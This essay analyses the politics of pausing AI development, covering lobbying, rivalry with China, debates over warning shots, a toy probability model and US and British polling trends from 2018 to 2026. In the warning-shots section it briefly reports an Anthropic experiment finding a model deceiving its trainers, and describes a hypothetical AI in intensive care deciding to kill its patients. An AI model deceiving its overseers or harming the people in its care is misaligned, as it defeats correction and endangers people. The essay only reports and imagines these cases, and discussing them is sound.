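Michael Dickens wants a pause as soon as possible because he thinks it will become harder to achieve. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), he argues that AI able to do most jobs as well as skilled people would be worth so much that companies would lobby intensely against a pause. Such AI would also make AI research easier, and a government would struggle to enforce a pause if one person in a garage could do work that used to require a team of PhDs. A commenter asked what would happen when AI companies sell shares to the public, which would give many more people a financial reason to oppose a pause.

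Dickens mostly describes obstacles to passing and enforcing a pause, but people may still want one. He admits that unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the money. Using AI also does not seem to make people like it. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, points out that many people already use AI a lot but its approval ratings are still terrible. A pause on training new models could leave existing products on sale, so users would lose only the improvements. Dependence would matter more if a pause threatened people's wages or pensions, and McGuire already calls AI the driving force behind the US economy.

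Industry lobbying could keep the rules loose even if support grows. In 2023 companies had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) blames better-organised opponents for a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington. However, companies that get more meetings do not necessarily get the rules they want.

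Rivalry with China may be harder for campaigners to overcome, because the same news can strengthen the case for or against restrictions. A model that can find flaws in almost any software gives people reason to fear AI, but also to fear that China will have such a model first. McGuire calls the American lead in AI "the priority on which all other national security priorities depend". He wants safety regulation and thinks a large lead would leave room for it, but he considers a pause politically unsustainable.

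In 2025 Brookings found voters less divided by party over technology than over most other subjects. Leicht doubts that this can last once AI becomes a major election issue, because politicians will connect it to their existing disputes. Sanders has long campaigned against corporate power and Senator Josh Hawley against big technology companies, and both now criticise AI companies on those grounds. Leicht expects support for AI rules to depend more on the economy and the national mood than on how dangerous AI is. If he is right, support might rise sharply in a recession and fall in the recovery, and polling from only one of those periods would give a misleading trend.

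People may also get used to AI doing alarming things. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and 2024, and each incident provoked anger in the region but no lasting response, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026). In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. That would once have seemed like science fiction, but news outlets now cover robotic assaults mainly as defence industry news.

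A near miss can make people less careful. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes that people can respond to one by becoming frightened or by concluding that the danger was exaggerated, since nothing happened. Some people hear about the many times someone nearly launched a nuclear weapon during the Cold War and conclude that nuclear war was never likely.

Predictions of disaster that do not seem to come true could do similar damage. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that people might decide pause advocates had "cried wolf", and that AI development would then go faster than if nobody had called for a pause. A successful pause is especially vulnerable to this, because if it prevents a catastrophe, sceptics can cite the absence of one as evidence that the pause was pointless.

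In *AI pause* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that one pause would make the next easier, because governments would already have systems for it and the public would have seen that technology can be controlled. She thinks many people dislike AI but believe they can do nothing about it. A commenter replied that COVID-19 restrictions may have made people less willing to accept such measures again. Another answered that lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, while a pause on AI research would barely affect most people.

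### Whether politics has to wait for a warning shot

Many people on both sides assume that governments will do little until a warning shot occurs. *Warning Shots* claims that people tend not to act without one, and gives a personal example: after a routine blood test showed high levels of fat in the blood, the writer immediately changed some habits already known to be unhealthy. But the writer had not had a heart attack, so the example suggests that clear evidence can sometimes prompt people to act before a disaster.

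Krueger thinks the usual comparisons with past disasters are misleading. After most accidents, survivors can write better rules. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and a smaller one may not come first, so a leader who understood this would have no reason to wait. He adds that people are mostly inattentive rather than indifferent, and that public statements and minor incidents can get their attention. He has seen the number of concerned people grow for more than 15 years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. However, this is his own experience, and the people an AI researcher meets are not a random sample.

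One commenter objected that most people's beliefs on such subjects are emotional, and change in response to vivid events rather than logical arguments. The commenter thought that even a fictional event might be enough, such as one in a detailed scenario, a film or a video game. This is a gap in Krueger's case, because he gives leaders a good reason not to wait, but they will act on it only if they believe the danger is real. A politician can follow every step of his argument and still consider the outcome very unlikely.

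Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people should not wait for a clear signal that human-level AI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had been just as willing to report it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but this happened in only three of eight groups.

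Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm and then mistakes the others' calm for a sign of safety. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that AI would have no such alarm, since experts could always say the latest achievement was easier than it looked. They could say this about chess, for example, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

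Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that people do not usually need such a moment, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks concern normally builds as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to speak. Climate change and the hole in the ozone layer became public concerns without such a moment. A commenter countered that COVID-19 and the Chernobyl accident show how badly this gradual process can fail.

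Grace's account fits events since 2023 better. The heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and many of their employees later signed one of their own, even though there was no agreed signal that it was time to worry. But Yudkowsky was right that each piece of evidence would be open to dispute. People still disagree, for example, about how serious the Hugging Face breach was.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, accepts that a disaster could change minds, but only if people already know enough to understand it. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines, decides its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled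 on another explanation. Others debate whether doctors should have kept such ill patients alive.

Elmore thinks even experts have wasted warnings. Safety researchers used to say that an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When an Anthropic experiment found a model doing something similar, they argued about whether it was the behaviour they had meant. Her claim about preparation is hard to disprove after an incident, because if the public ignores it, one can always say that people were not prepared enough. A fairer test would measure what people knew before an incident and compare how better-informed and worse-informed people reacted.

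Two cyberattacks suggest that an incident has to disrupt ordinary life to get attention. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares the 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security field remember it. The Colonial Pipeline attack caused panic buying and queues for petrol, and the White House got involved, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls.

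A disaster that gets attention will build support for restricting AI only if people blame AI and want less of it. If a terrorist designed a virus with AI's help, investigators might never find out, just as scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 came from. Even if investigators did find out, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against such attacks. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects companies to make this argument. It also argues that only a fairly weak AI could cause a disaster that people survive, so the public might learn nothing from it about superintelligence.

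### Whether an early push for a pause backfires

Leicht agrees that advocates should prepare, but thinks campaigning for a pause is the wrong way to do it. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026 in response to the data-centre moratorium that Sanders had introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He argues that even someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose the moratorium.

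According to Leicht, the main backers of a pause in Congress are on the populist left and right, and the moderates whose votes a bill needs to reach 60 in the Senate distrust both. A wider coalition might form after a shock, but most of its members would care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and extinction would be a minor concern. They would agree on whatever was popular with all of them. With an election coming, politicians would pass a pause that applied only in the United States and leave the international treaty for later. Leicht expects that computing power, money and researchers would then move to other countries, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy, making this partial pause worse than none.

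Campaigners often reply that an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. Leicht answered that this requires moderates who share the campaigners' goal, and he could not find any. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours. Others could easily show that they were not against technology by condemning it. Leicht would prefer to begin with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build independent auditing, and only then write narrow laws for the problems the auditors found.

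In *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), Krueger accused Leicht of assuming that politics would stay the same, when AI was gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue. He also expected the president to veto a pause that applied only to the United States, or to negotiate an international one instead. His best point was that if auditors discover that a system is too dangerous to build, the discovery is not much use unless someone has prepared a way to stop.

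Leicht replied in the comments that Krueger's hopes depended on an unlikely balance of power, in which security officials could delay a popular pause through months or years of negotiation but could not block it. He also thought safety campaigners could easily have enough influence to damage their own cause but not enough to write the law.

Events since March partly support each of them. The employees' statement and Amodei's call for a slowdown show that there are now moderates who share some of the campaigners' concerns, although they are in companies rather than in Congress. But the employees did not ask for a pause, and Amodei rejected one, much as Leicht had predicted moderates would. It is unclear whether the campaign for a pause helped these moderates emerge. A protest organiser who commented on Grace's essay said that a demonstration had prompted OpenAI to write about coordinated slowdowns,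 but kept the evidence private.

### Premises that evidence can test

Evidence cannot settle all of these disagreements. Krueger judges a policy by whether it would prevent extinction, while Leicht puts more weight on whether it could pass in a useful form. Surveys cannot determine which standard is better, or whether a single AI incident could kill everyone. Evidence could count against the premises in the table, however, because they are about how people and governments behave.

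| Empirical premise | What it supports | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People worry more as AI becomes more capable | Growth | Concern stays level or falls in repeated surveys while models improve |
| People who fear for their jobs want to limit AI development | Growth | They choose benefits or retraining instead when pollsters offer both |
| Leaders who understand the danger act on it | Growth | Leaders who say they accept the risk still oppose any slowdown |
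| People who depend on AI oppose restricting it | Decline | Regular users support restriction as much as other people do |
| Repeated warnings and incidents lose their effect | Decline | Later ones change opinion as much as earlier ones |
| AI becomes a partisan issue | Decline or volatility | Republican and Democratic voters give similar answers as AI gets more attention |
| An unprepared public misreads an incident | Preparing the public early | People who knew little about AI risk react like those who knew a lot |
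| Demanding a pause hurts milder proposals | Avoiding an early pause campaign | Milder bills gain support after campaigners demand a pause |

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows which of these disagreements matters most to someone who is relying on a warning shot. The numbers are invented. Suppose that survivable warning shots happen at random at an average rate of w per year, and irreversible catastrophes at a rate of c, and that neither affects the other. The two kinds of event then occur in the ratio w to c, so the first one is a warning shot with probability w/(w + c). If a is the chance that society responds well enough to prevent the catastrophe, the chance that the first event is a warning and people use it is

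P = a × w/(w + c)

Let w be 0.3 (about one warning shot every three years), c be 0.1 (one catastrophe per decade) and a be 20%.

| Assumptions | Warning shot comes first | Adequate response | Result (P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Warning shots twice as frequent | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| Catastrophes half as frequent | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| Adequate response twice as likely | 75% | 40% | 30% |

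Doubling the frequency of warning shots, w, barely raises P, because a warning shot would probably come before a catastrophe anyway. Even if one were certain to come first, P would be only 20%. Doubling the chance of an adequate response, by contrast, doubles P. The frequency of warning shots matters nearly as much only if they are much rarer than catastrophes. For example, doubling w from 0.01 raises the chance that a warning shot comes first from 9% to 17%.

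Under the formula, society gets only one chance to respond well. If people could respond badly to one warning shot and still respond well to the next, and a stayed the same, the chance of eventually responding well in time would be aw/(aw + c), or 37.5% with the starting values. If people became used to incidents, and a halved after each one they ignored, the chance would be about 22%. If they instead learned from each failure, and a doubled every time until it reached 100%, the chance would be about 52%. Habituation could therefore matter more than the number of warning shots.

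The model's least realistic assumption is that rates are constant. Catastrophes probably become more likely as AI becomes more powerful, so a late warning shot leaves less time than an early one. The model also ignores the possibility that governments will act before anything goes wrong, as Krueger hopes they will. Nobody has data to estimate c, but past disasters and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about a.

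## Surveys that repeat the same question, 2018 to 2026

Only repeated surveys can show whether people worry more as AI becomes more capable. Most surveys about AI describe a single moment, and comparable figures over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). To measure a trend, pollsters have to keep both the question and the answer options the same. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) let Americans answer that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects. Three weeks later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) offered different answers, and 31% chose a positive one, though optimism had almost certainly not doubled in that time.

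### The pollsters and their questions

Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 people surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

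Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated many questions from April 2025, including whether AI will do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives. It asked that question a third time for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, while 52% of Gallup's respondents said in 2026 that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. This difference probably explains much of why Quinnipiac's respondents choose "more harm" more often than Gallup's.

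YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel and weights their answers to match the population. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It has since asked smaller samples the same question. YouGov (2025) also reports results from several surveys for two other questions, one about AI's effects on society and one about whether workers fear for their own jobs.

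Two academic projects come closer to measuring support for restriction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, one from late 2021 and two from 2023. Participants answered questions about banning some kinds of AI, including sentient AI (AI that can have good and bad experiences). *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 Americans every day since 18 April 2024 through a website that pays people to take part in research. The daily sample is small because Jason Jones, a sociologist, pays for the survey himself.

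For Britain, Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) compares attitudes to AI products in 2023 and 2026, and New Humanist quotes two YouGov polls on the most likely causes of human extinction.

| Pollster | Question and answer counted | Sample | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | US adults; 3,488 in 2026 | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
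| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | US adults | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | US adults | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55%; September 2026: 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | US adults | April 2025: 69%; March 2026: 74% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | Employed US adults | May 2023: 24%; April 2025: 21%; March 2026: 30% |
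| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | US adults; 20,810 in April 2023, 1,989 in November 2023, about 1,100 in most later polls | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; 2024: 39%; December 2024: 36%; March 2025: 37%; June 2025: 43%; April 2026: 45% |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | US adults; about 1,100 in the latest polls | December 2024: 34%; March 2025: 40%; April 2025: 41%; June 2025: 47%; April 2026: 46% |
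| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI | Employed US adults | July 2023: 35%; March 2024: 35%; August 2024: 34%; June 2025: 35%; April 2026: 36% |
| Anthis and colleagues | Support for banning sentient AI, and for banning smarter-than-human AI | US adults; 1,232 in 2021, 1,169 and 1,099 in 2023 | 2023: 69% and 63%, with more opposition to building such systems than in 2021 |
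| Jones | Agreement with "I support further development of artificial intelligence", from −3 to +3 | 8,551 US adults in total | First 30 days (spring 2024): 0.99; last 30 days (May 2026): 0.46 |
| Ipsos | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | British adults | 2023: 46%; 2026: 38% |
| New Humanist | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction | British adults | 2022: 7%; 2023: 17% |

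Some of the movement in the table is random. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a sample of 1,100, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise in concern about extinction from 37% to 43% in spring 2025 only just exceeds this margin, and the later rise from 43% to 45% is too small to be evidence of a change by itself. Several polls moving in the same direction are better evidence than a difference between any two.

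### The jump in 2023

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the largest change in the yearly figures. Pew Research Center found increases of 13 to 16 points in every age group. Over the same period, the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The open letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023, and the statement on extinction risk in May. A yearly survey cannot separate the effects of these events, but the AIMS survey narrows the possible causes slightly. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in April and May 2023 than in late 2021. Almost all of the 2023 interviews took place before the extinction statement, so the statement can explain little of that increase. ChatGPT, the open letter and the news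 coverage of both remain possible causes.

This jump fits the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which a striking event alarms a public that had mostly ignored the problem. It also fits Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's argument that information must be new to change opinion, because most people had never before used a program like ChatGPT or heard company heads warn about their own products. In Zaller's theory, the whole public moves when leaders agree, and in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity (42% and 45%).

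In early April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could cause human extinction. The series therefore has no reading from before the jump in concern, and any later decline is measured from a time of unusually heavy news coverage.

### A plateau on one measure and a dip on others

The series show different trends over the next two years. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). It was 39% at some point in 2024, and MarketingProfs reports 36% for a poll of 1,110 adults that ended on 3 December that year. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Jones found that support for further AI development rose from April 2024 to April 2025. But the share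 who were more concerned than excited fell only from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. If people's concern and excitement about AI both weakened by the same amount, the share who were more concerned than excited could stay level. A question about how concerned people are about extinction measures only one feeling, so any decline is easier to see.

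A steady national figure can also hide opposite changes in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew Research Center emphasises the young adults, but the decline among the older group is almost as large. Ageing explains only a little of this decline. Over three years, about a fifth of a fifteen-year age band is replaced by people who were previously too young for it. If 48% of these newcomers were more concerned than excited, the same share as among people in their 30s and 40s in 2023, and nobody changed their mind, the figure would have fallen to about 57% (0.8 × 59 + 0.2 × 48). The other ten points or so must have come from changed opinions or from chance, which has more effect on small groups.

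Downs's theory fits this period fairly well, though he wrote about attention and these surveys measure worry. He expected interest to decline after the first alarm but stay above its earlier level. In 2025, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was still 12 points higher than in 2022.

The dip could also mean that Karnofsky's fear came true and people decided the experts of 2023 had cried wolf. The surveys don't show whether people grew tired of warnings or just lost interest. If they did grow tired of warnings, the effect was temporary, because concern later rose again.

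### The rise since spring 2025

Several survey series changed direction at about the same time. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and that the share expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% to 47% in the six months to June. Jones estimated that the daily figures changed direction on 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days. Support for further AI development rose by about 0.41 points a year on the seven-point scale before that date and fell by about 0.98 points a year afterwards. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and the model explains only about a quarter of the day-to-day variation. But the surveys use different questions and recruit people differently, so a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement on timing.

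The rise was large on some measures and small or absent on others. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven. Many people may therefore have been forming a first opinion of AI, more often a negative one. Meanwhile, the share more concerned than excited rose by two points. The share expecting harm to society did not rise between June 2025 and April 2026, and the share expecting benefits grew from 26% to 31%.

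Worry about AI has risen sharply since early 2025, but it is almost the same as in 2023. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction, compared with 45% in April 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good went from 40% to 39%. AI improved enormously over those three years, so these figures count against the simplest argument for growing support, that people worry more whenever AI becomes more capable.

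A weaker version of the argument could still be right, because people can only react to progress they notice. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share saying it is worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but did not fall for making hiring recommendations. These changes are small compared with how much the technology changed. If people later notice more of the progress at once, perhaps because AI starts doing their own work, worry could rise faster than it has so far.

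Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs in general:

- The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, as Pew Research Center reports.
- On a similar question about the next ten years, Gallup found an increase from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.
- The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year, according to Quinnipiac University Poll.

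Fear for one's own job has grown less consistently. In Quinnipiac's polls, it rose from 21% to 30% of workers between April 2025 and March 2026, but in YouGov's it has stayed between 34% and 36% since 2023. In April 2026, only 2% of Americans told YouGov they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. McGuire's forecast that AI will decide how people vote depends on job losses affecting them personally, which few people had experienced by spring 2026.

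The surveys also give little support to the idea that people come to accept AI by using it. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, but expectations of harm also rose. Regular users like AI more than other people do. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to benefit society and 27% expected the opposite. But people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use it.

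Wlezien's thermostat theory is about demand for policy, so only a few of these questions can test it. The best one is whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law to replace the executive order that Trump had revoked. Worry was rising and policy was no stricter, so the theory predicts more demand for rules. The share saying the government was not doing enough did rise, from 69% to 74%, although some of the increase could be chance.

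The theory may also help explain the fall in support for "further" AI development. A woman who wants AI to be about as capable as it was in 2025 would support further development in 2024, because AI had not yet reached that level, and oppose it in 2026, because it had. In Wlezien's terms, P (here the level of AI rather than the strictness of the rules) has risen, while P*, the level she wants, has stayed the same. Some of the decline that Jones measured could come from people like her, who now have as much AI as they want and are no more afraid of it than before.

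Kingdon's policy windows and Granovetter's thresholds are about laws and collective action, so none of these surveys can confirm or refute them.

### The split between liberals and conservatives

The share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives fell from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, the increase among them alone would add almost five points to the national figure.

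Answers to other questions differed by party in a similar way. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Jones found that Republicans had supported AI development more than Democrats did in every month since December 2024, and that support changed at different rates in the two parties.

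Zaller's theory predicts that the parties' voters will move apart when their leaders disagree. They have, but the gap in support appeared nearly two years before Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence and Trump rejected a slowdown. Voters may have been responding to earlier cues, such as the prominence of technology executives around Trump. Jones suggests another explanation, that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the federal government. Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the gap appeared. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so if Jones is right, the gap should narrow somewhat, even if nobody changes their arguments about AI.

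Conservatives have not become less worried about extinction, even though a president most of them support wants AI to advance quickly. Perhaps they are hearing conflicting cues, since Republican politicians such as Hawley criticise AI companies. Comparing people who follow politics closely with people who do not would test Zaller's theory more directly, because the attentive ones should have moved furthest apart. The published figures do not separate these two groups.

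A rise in support among liberals alone may help advocates of a pause win Democratic primaries. But it is less useful to them than an equal rise across the public, because a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate usually needs some Republican votes.

### Britain and other countries

British opinion has also become more negative, which suggests that American party politics doesn't fully explain the trend. Ipsos found that the share of Britons who think AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. In 2026, 29% were excited by such products, down eight points from a year earlier. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* describes a growing belief among British adults that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

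People in Britain and the United States may be unusually nervous about AI. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous. Across all 32 countries, an average of 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. Ipsos describes the main English-speaking countries as a more anxious group. A trend in those countries does not show that the world as a whole is turning against AI, but it could still affect AI development everywhere because many of the leading companies are American.

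### Worry and support for a pause

Most of these series measure worry, and none of those in the table measures support for a pause. Worry is a poor proxy for that support. In April 2023, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but only 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Many evidently supported a pause for other reasons, or saw it as an easy precaution against something they did not expect.

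Conversely, people who worry about AI may still want companies to develop it. In May 2026 the average answer to Jones's question was 0.46, which is still on the supportive side of neutral. A month later, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited. Jones's respondents are not a perfect cross-section of the country, and people who take online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than others. Even so, the two results are compatible, because a person can be nervous about AI at work and still hope that it cures diseases.

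The AIMS survey is the closest thing to a series on bans. Anthis and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans became more opposed to building AI with a mind of its own, and that in 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These results end before the dip in concern and the later rise. The researchers also found widespread support for slowing AI development, but they only added those questions in 2023, because politicians had started to debate the subject, so the answers cannot show a trend.

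Earlier surveys also measured support for AI development, but with different wording. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 41% of Americans supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it. From 2020 to 2022, Jones and a colleague asked a similar question every week, with answers from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In 82 weeks the average never fell below the midpoint of 4, and in April 2022 it was 4.48. On the scale of the later daily survey, this would be 0.48, almost exactly the figure for May 2026. The two figures may be similar by coincidence, so they don't establish that support rose after ChatGPT and then returned to its earlier level. People in the earlier survey said how much they opposed or supported development, while people in the later one said how much they agreed with a supportive statement, and many people find it easier to agree with a statement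 than to disagree.

### Total change and individual change

Most of these pollsters interview different people each time. The AIMS researchers excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier wave, and Jones recruits new respondents every day. This keeps earlier questions from influencing later answers, but it means the surveys measure changes in overall opinion and can't be used to identify which people changed their minds.

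Nearly identical poll results can hide large changes in individual opinion. Concern about extinction went from 46% in April 2023 to 45% in April 2026. It could be that one person in a hundred stopped worrying and nobody else changed their mind. It could also be that all of the original 46% stopped worrying while a different 45% of the population started, so that 91 people in a hundred changed their minds. The true number is surely somewhere in between, but we can't work it out from these two polls.

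How the public would react to a warning or an incident depends partly on whether individuals keep the same view over time. If most people have held the same view since 2023, campaigners can rely on their existing supporters but will find it hard to persuade others. If people change their answers often, support could rise quickly after an incident and disappear just as quickly. Researchers could find out by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Pew Research Center already draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it may be able to compare some people's answers from 2023 and 2026, but its published trend gives only the totals.

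## How question wording, trade-offs and priorities change the result

In September 2026, two pollsters asked Americans how fast AI companies should develop the technology. CBS News and YouGov found that 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and a week later Quinnipiac University found that 77% did. The two polls offered different answer options, which Hendrix lists.

| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | Share | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Share |
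| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Stop development | 12% |
| Slow down developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 47% | Slow down development | 43% |
| Keep developing powerful AI systems at the current pace | 14% | Keep the current pace of development as it is now | 37% |
| Move faster in developing powerful AI systems | 5% | Speed up development | 7% |
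| Don't know or no answer | 4% | | |

The 22-point gap between the polls is too large to be explained by chance. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults and CBS 2,051, so the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points. The largest difference was in the share of people content with the current pace, which was 37% in one poll and 14% in the other. Support for stopping was 18 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, but support for slowing down was only 4 points higher.

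The condition "until their safety can be evaluated" probably explains much of this, because it gives a reason to stop and implies that the stop would be temporary. Suppose someone is content with the pace of AI but thinks companies should test each model before building a bigger one. That person would probably tell CBS to keep the current pace and might tell Quinnipiac to stop. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes software for reading X-rays. Because the two polls differ in several ways, we can't tell how much each difference matters.

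The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This fairly summarizes the CBS figures, but Quinnipiac's figures alone could have supported a headline that nearly a third of Americans want to stop it.

Other pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, and people can say yes without supporting any policy. In late September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, that AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the figure at 54% among Republicans, but only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop or slow down. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down while China continues.

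Including a "not sure" option can create a false trend. The share of people saying AI was moving too fast was 57% in a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research (2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, after a summer of AI incidents. But 15% of Blue Rose's respondents answered "not sure", while AP-NORC reported almost nobody without an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 67% in March (57 ÷ 85) and about 65% in September. If the unsure people would have split like everyone else, there was no rise.

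Differences in question wording can also be mistaken for a change in opinion about extinction. In April 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The summer's incidents may have frightened some people, but it is also much easier to agree that something could be a threat than that it will kill everyone.

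### YouGov's wording test of April 2023

In its first poll on a pause, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said they would. After people criticised the poll, YouGov ran a wording test in April 2023.

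The question included only one side's argument, so YouGov tested three versions on random parts of a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens. One left out the letter, one repeated the original question, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

| Version of the question | Date | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question, first poll | 3 April | 69% | 13% |
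| No mention of the letter | 7–11 April | 57% | 22% |
| Original question, repeated | 7–11 April | 61% | 19% |
| Letter and its critics | 7–11 April | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". About 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is roughly 7 points. The test therefore rules out a very large effect but not a small one. The versions differed only in the arguments given before the question. All three groups were asked whether they supported or opposed the same six-month pause, and none could choose a slowdown or safety standards instead.

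The drop from 69% to 61% is more interesting, because the question was identical. Support may have faded as the letter left the news. But in the second poll, YouGov first asked people about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI may have seemed less urgent after they had thought about nuclear war. The second sample also excluded non-citizens, and chance could account for several of the eight points. The drop is therefore weak evidence that support faded. Even if it did fade in that week, we could infer little about how support changes over several years.

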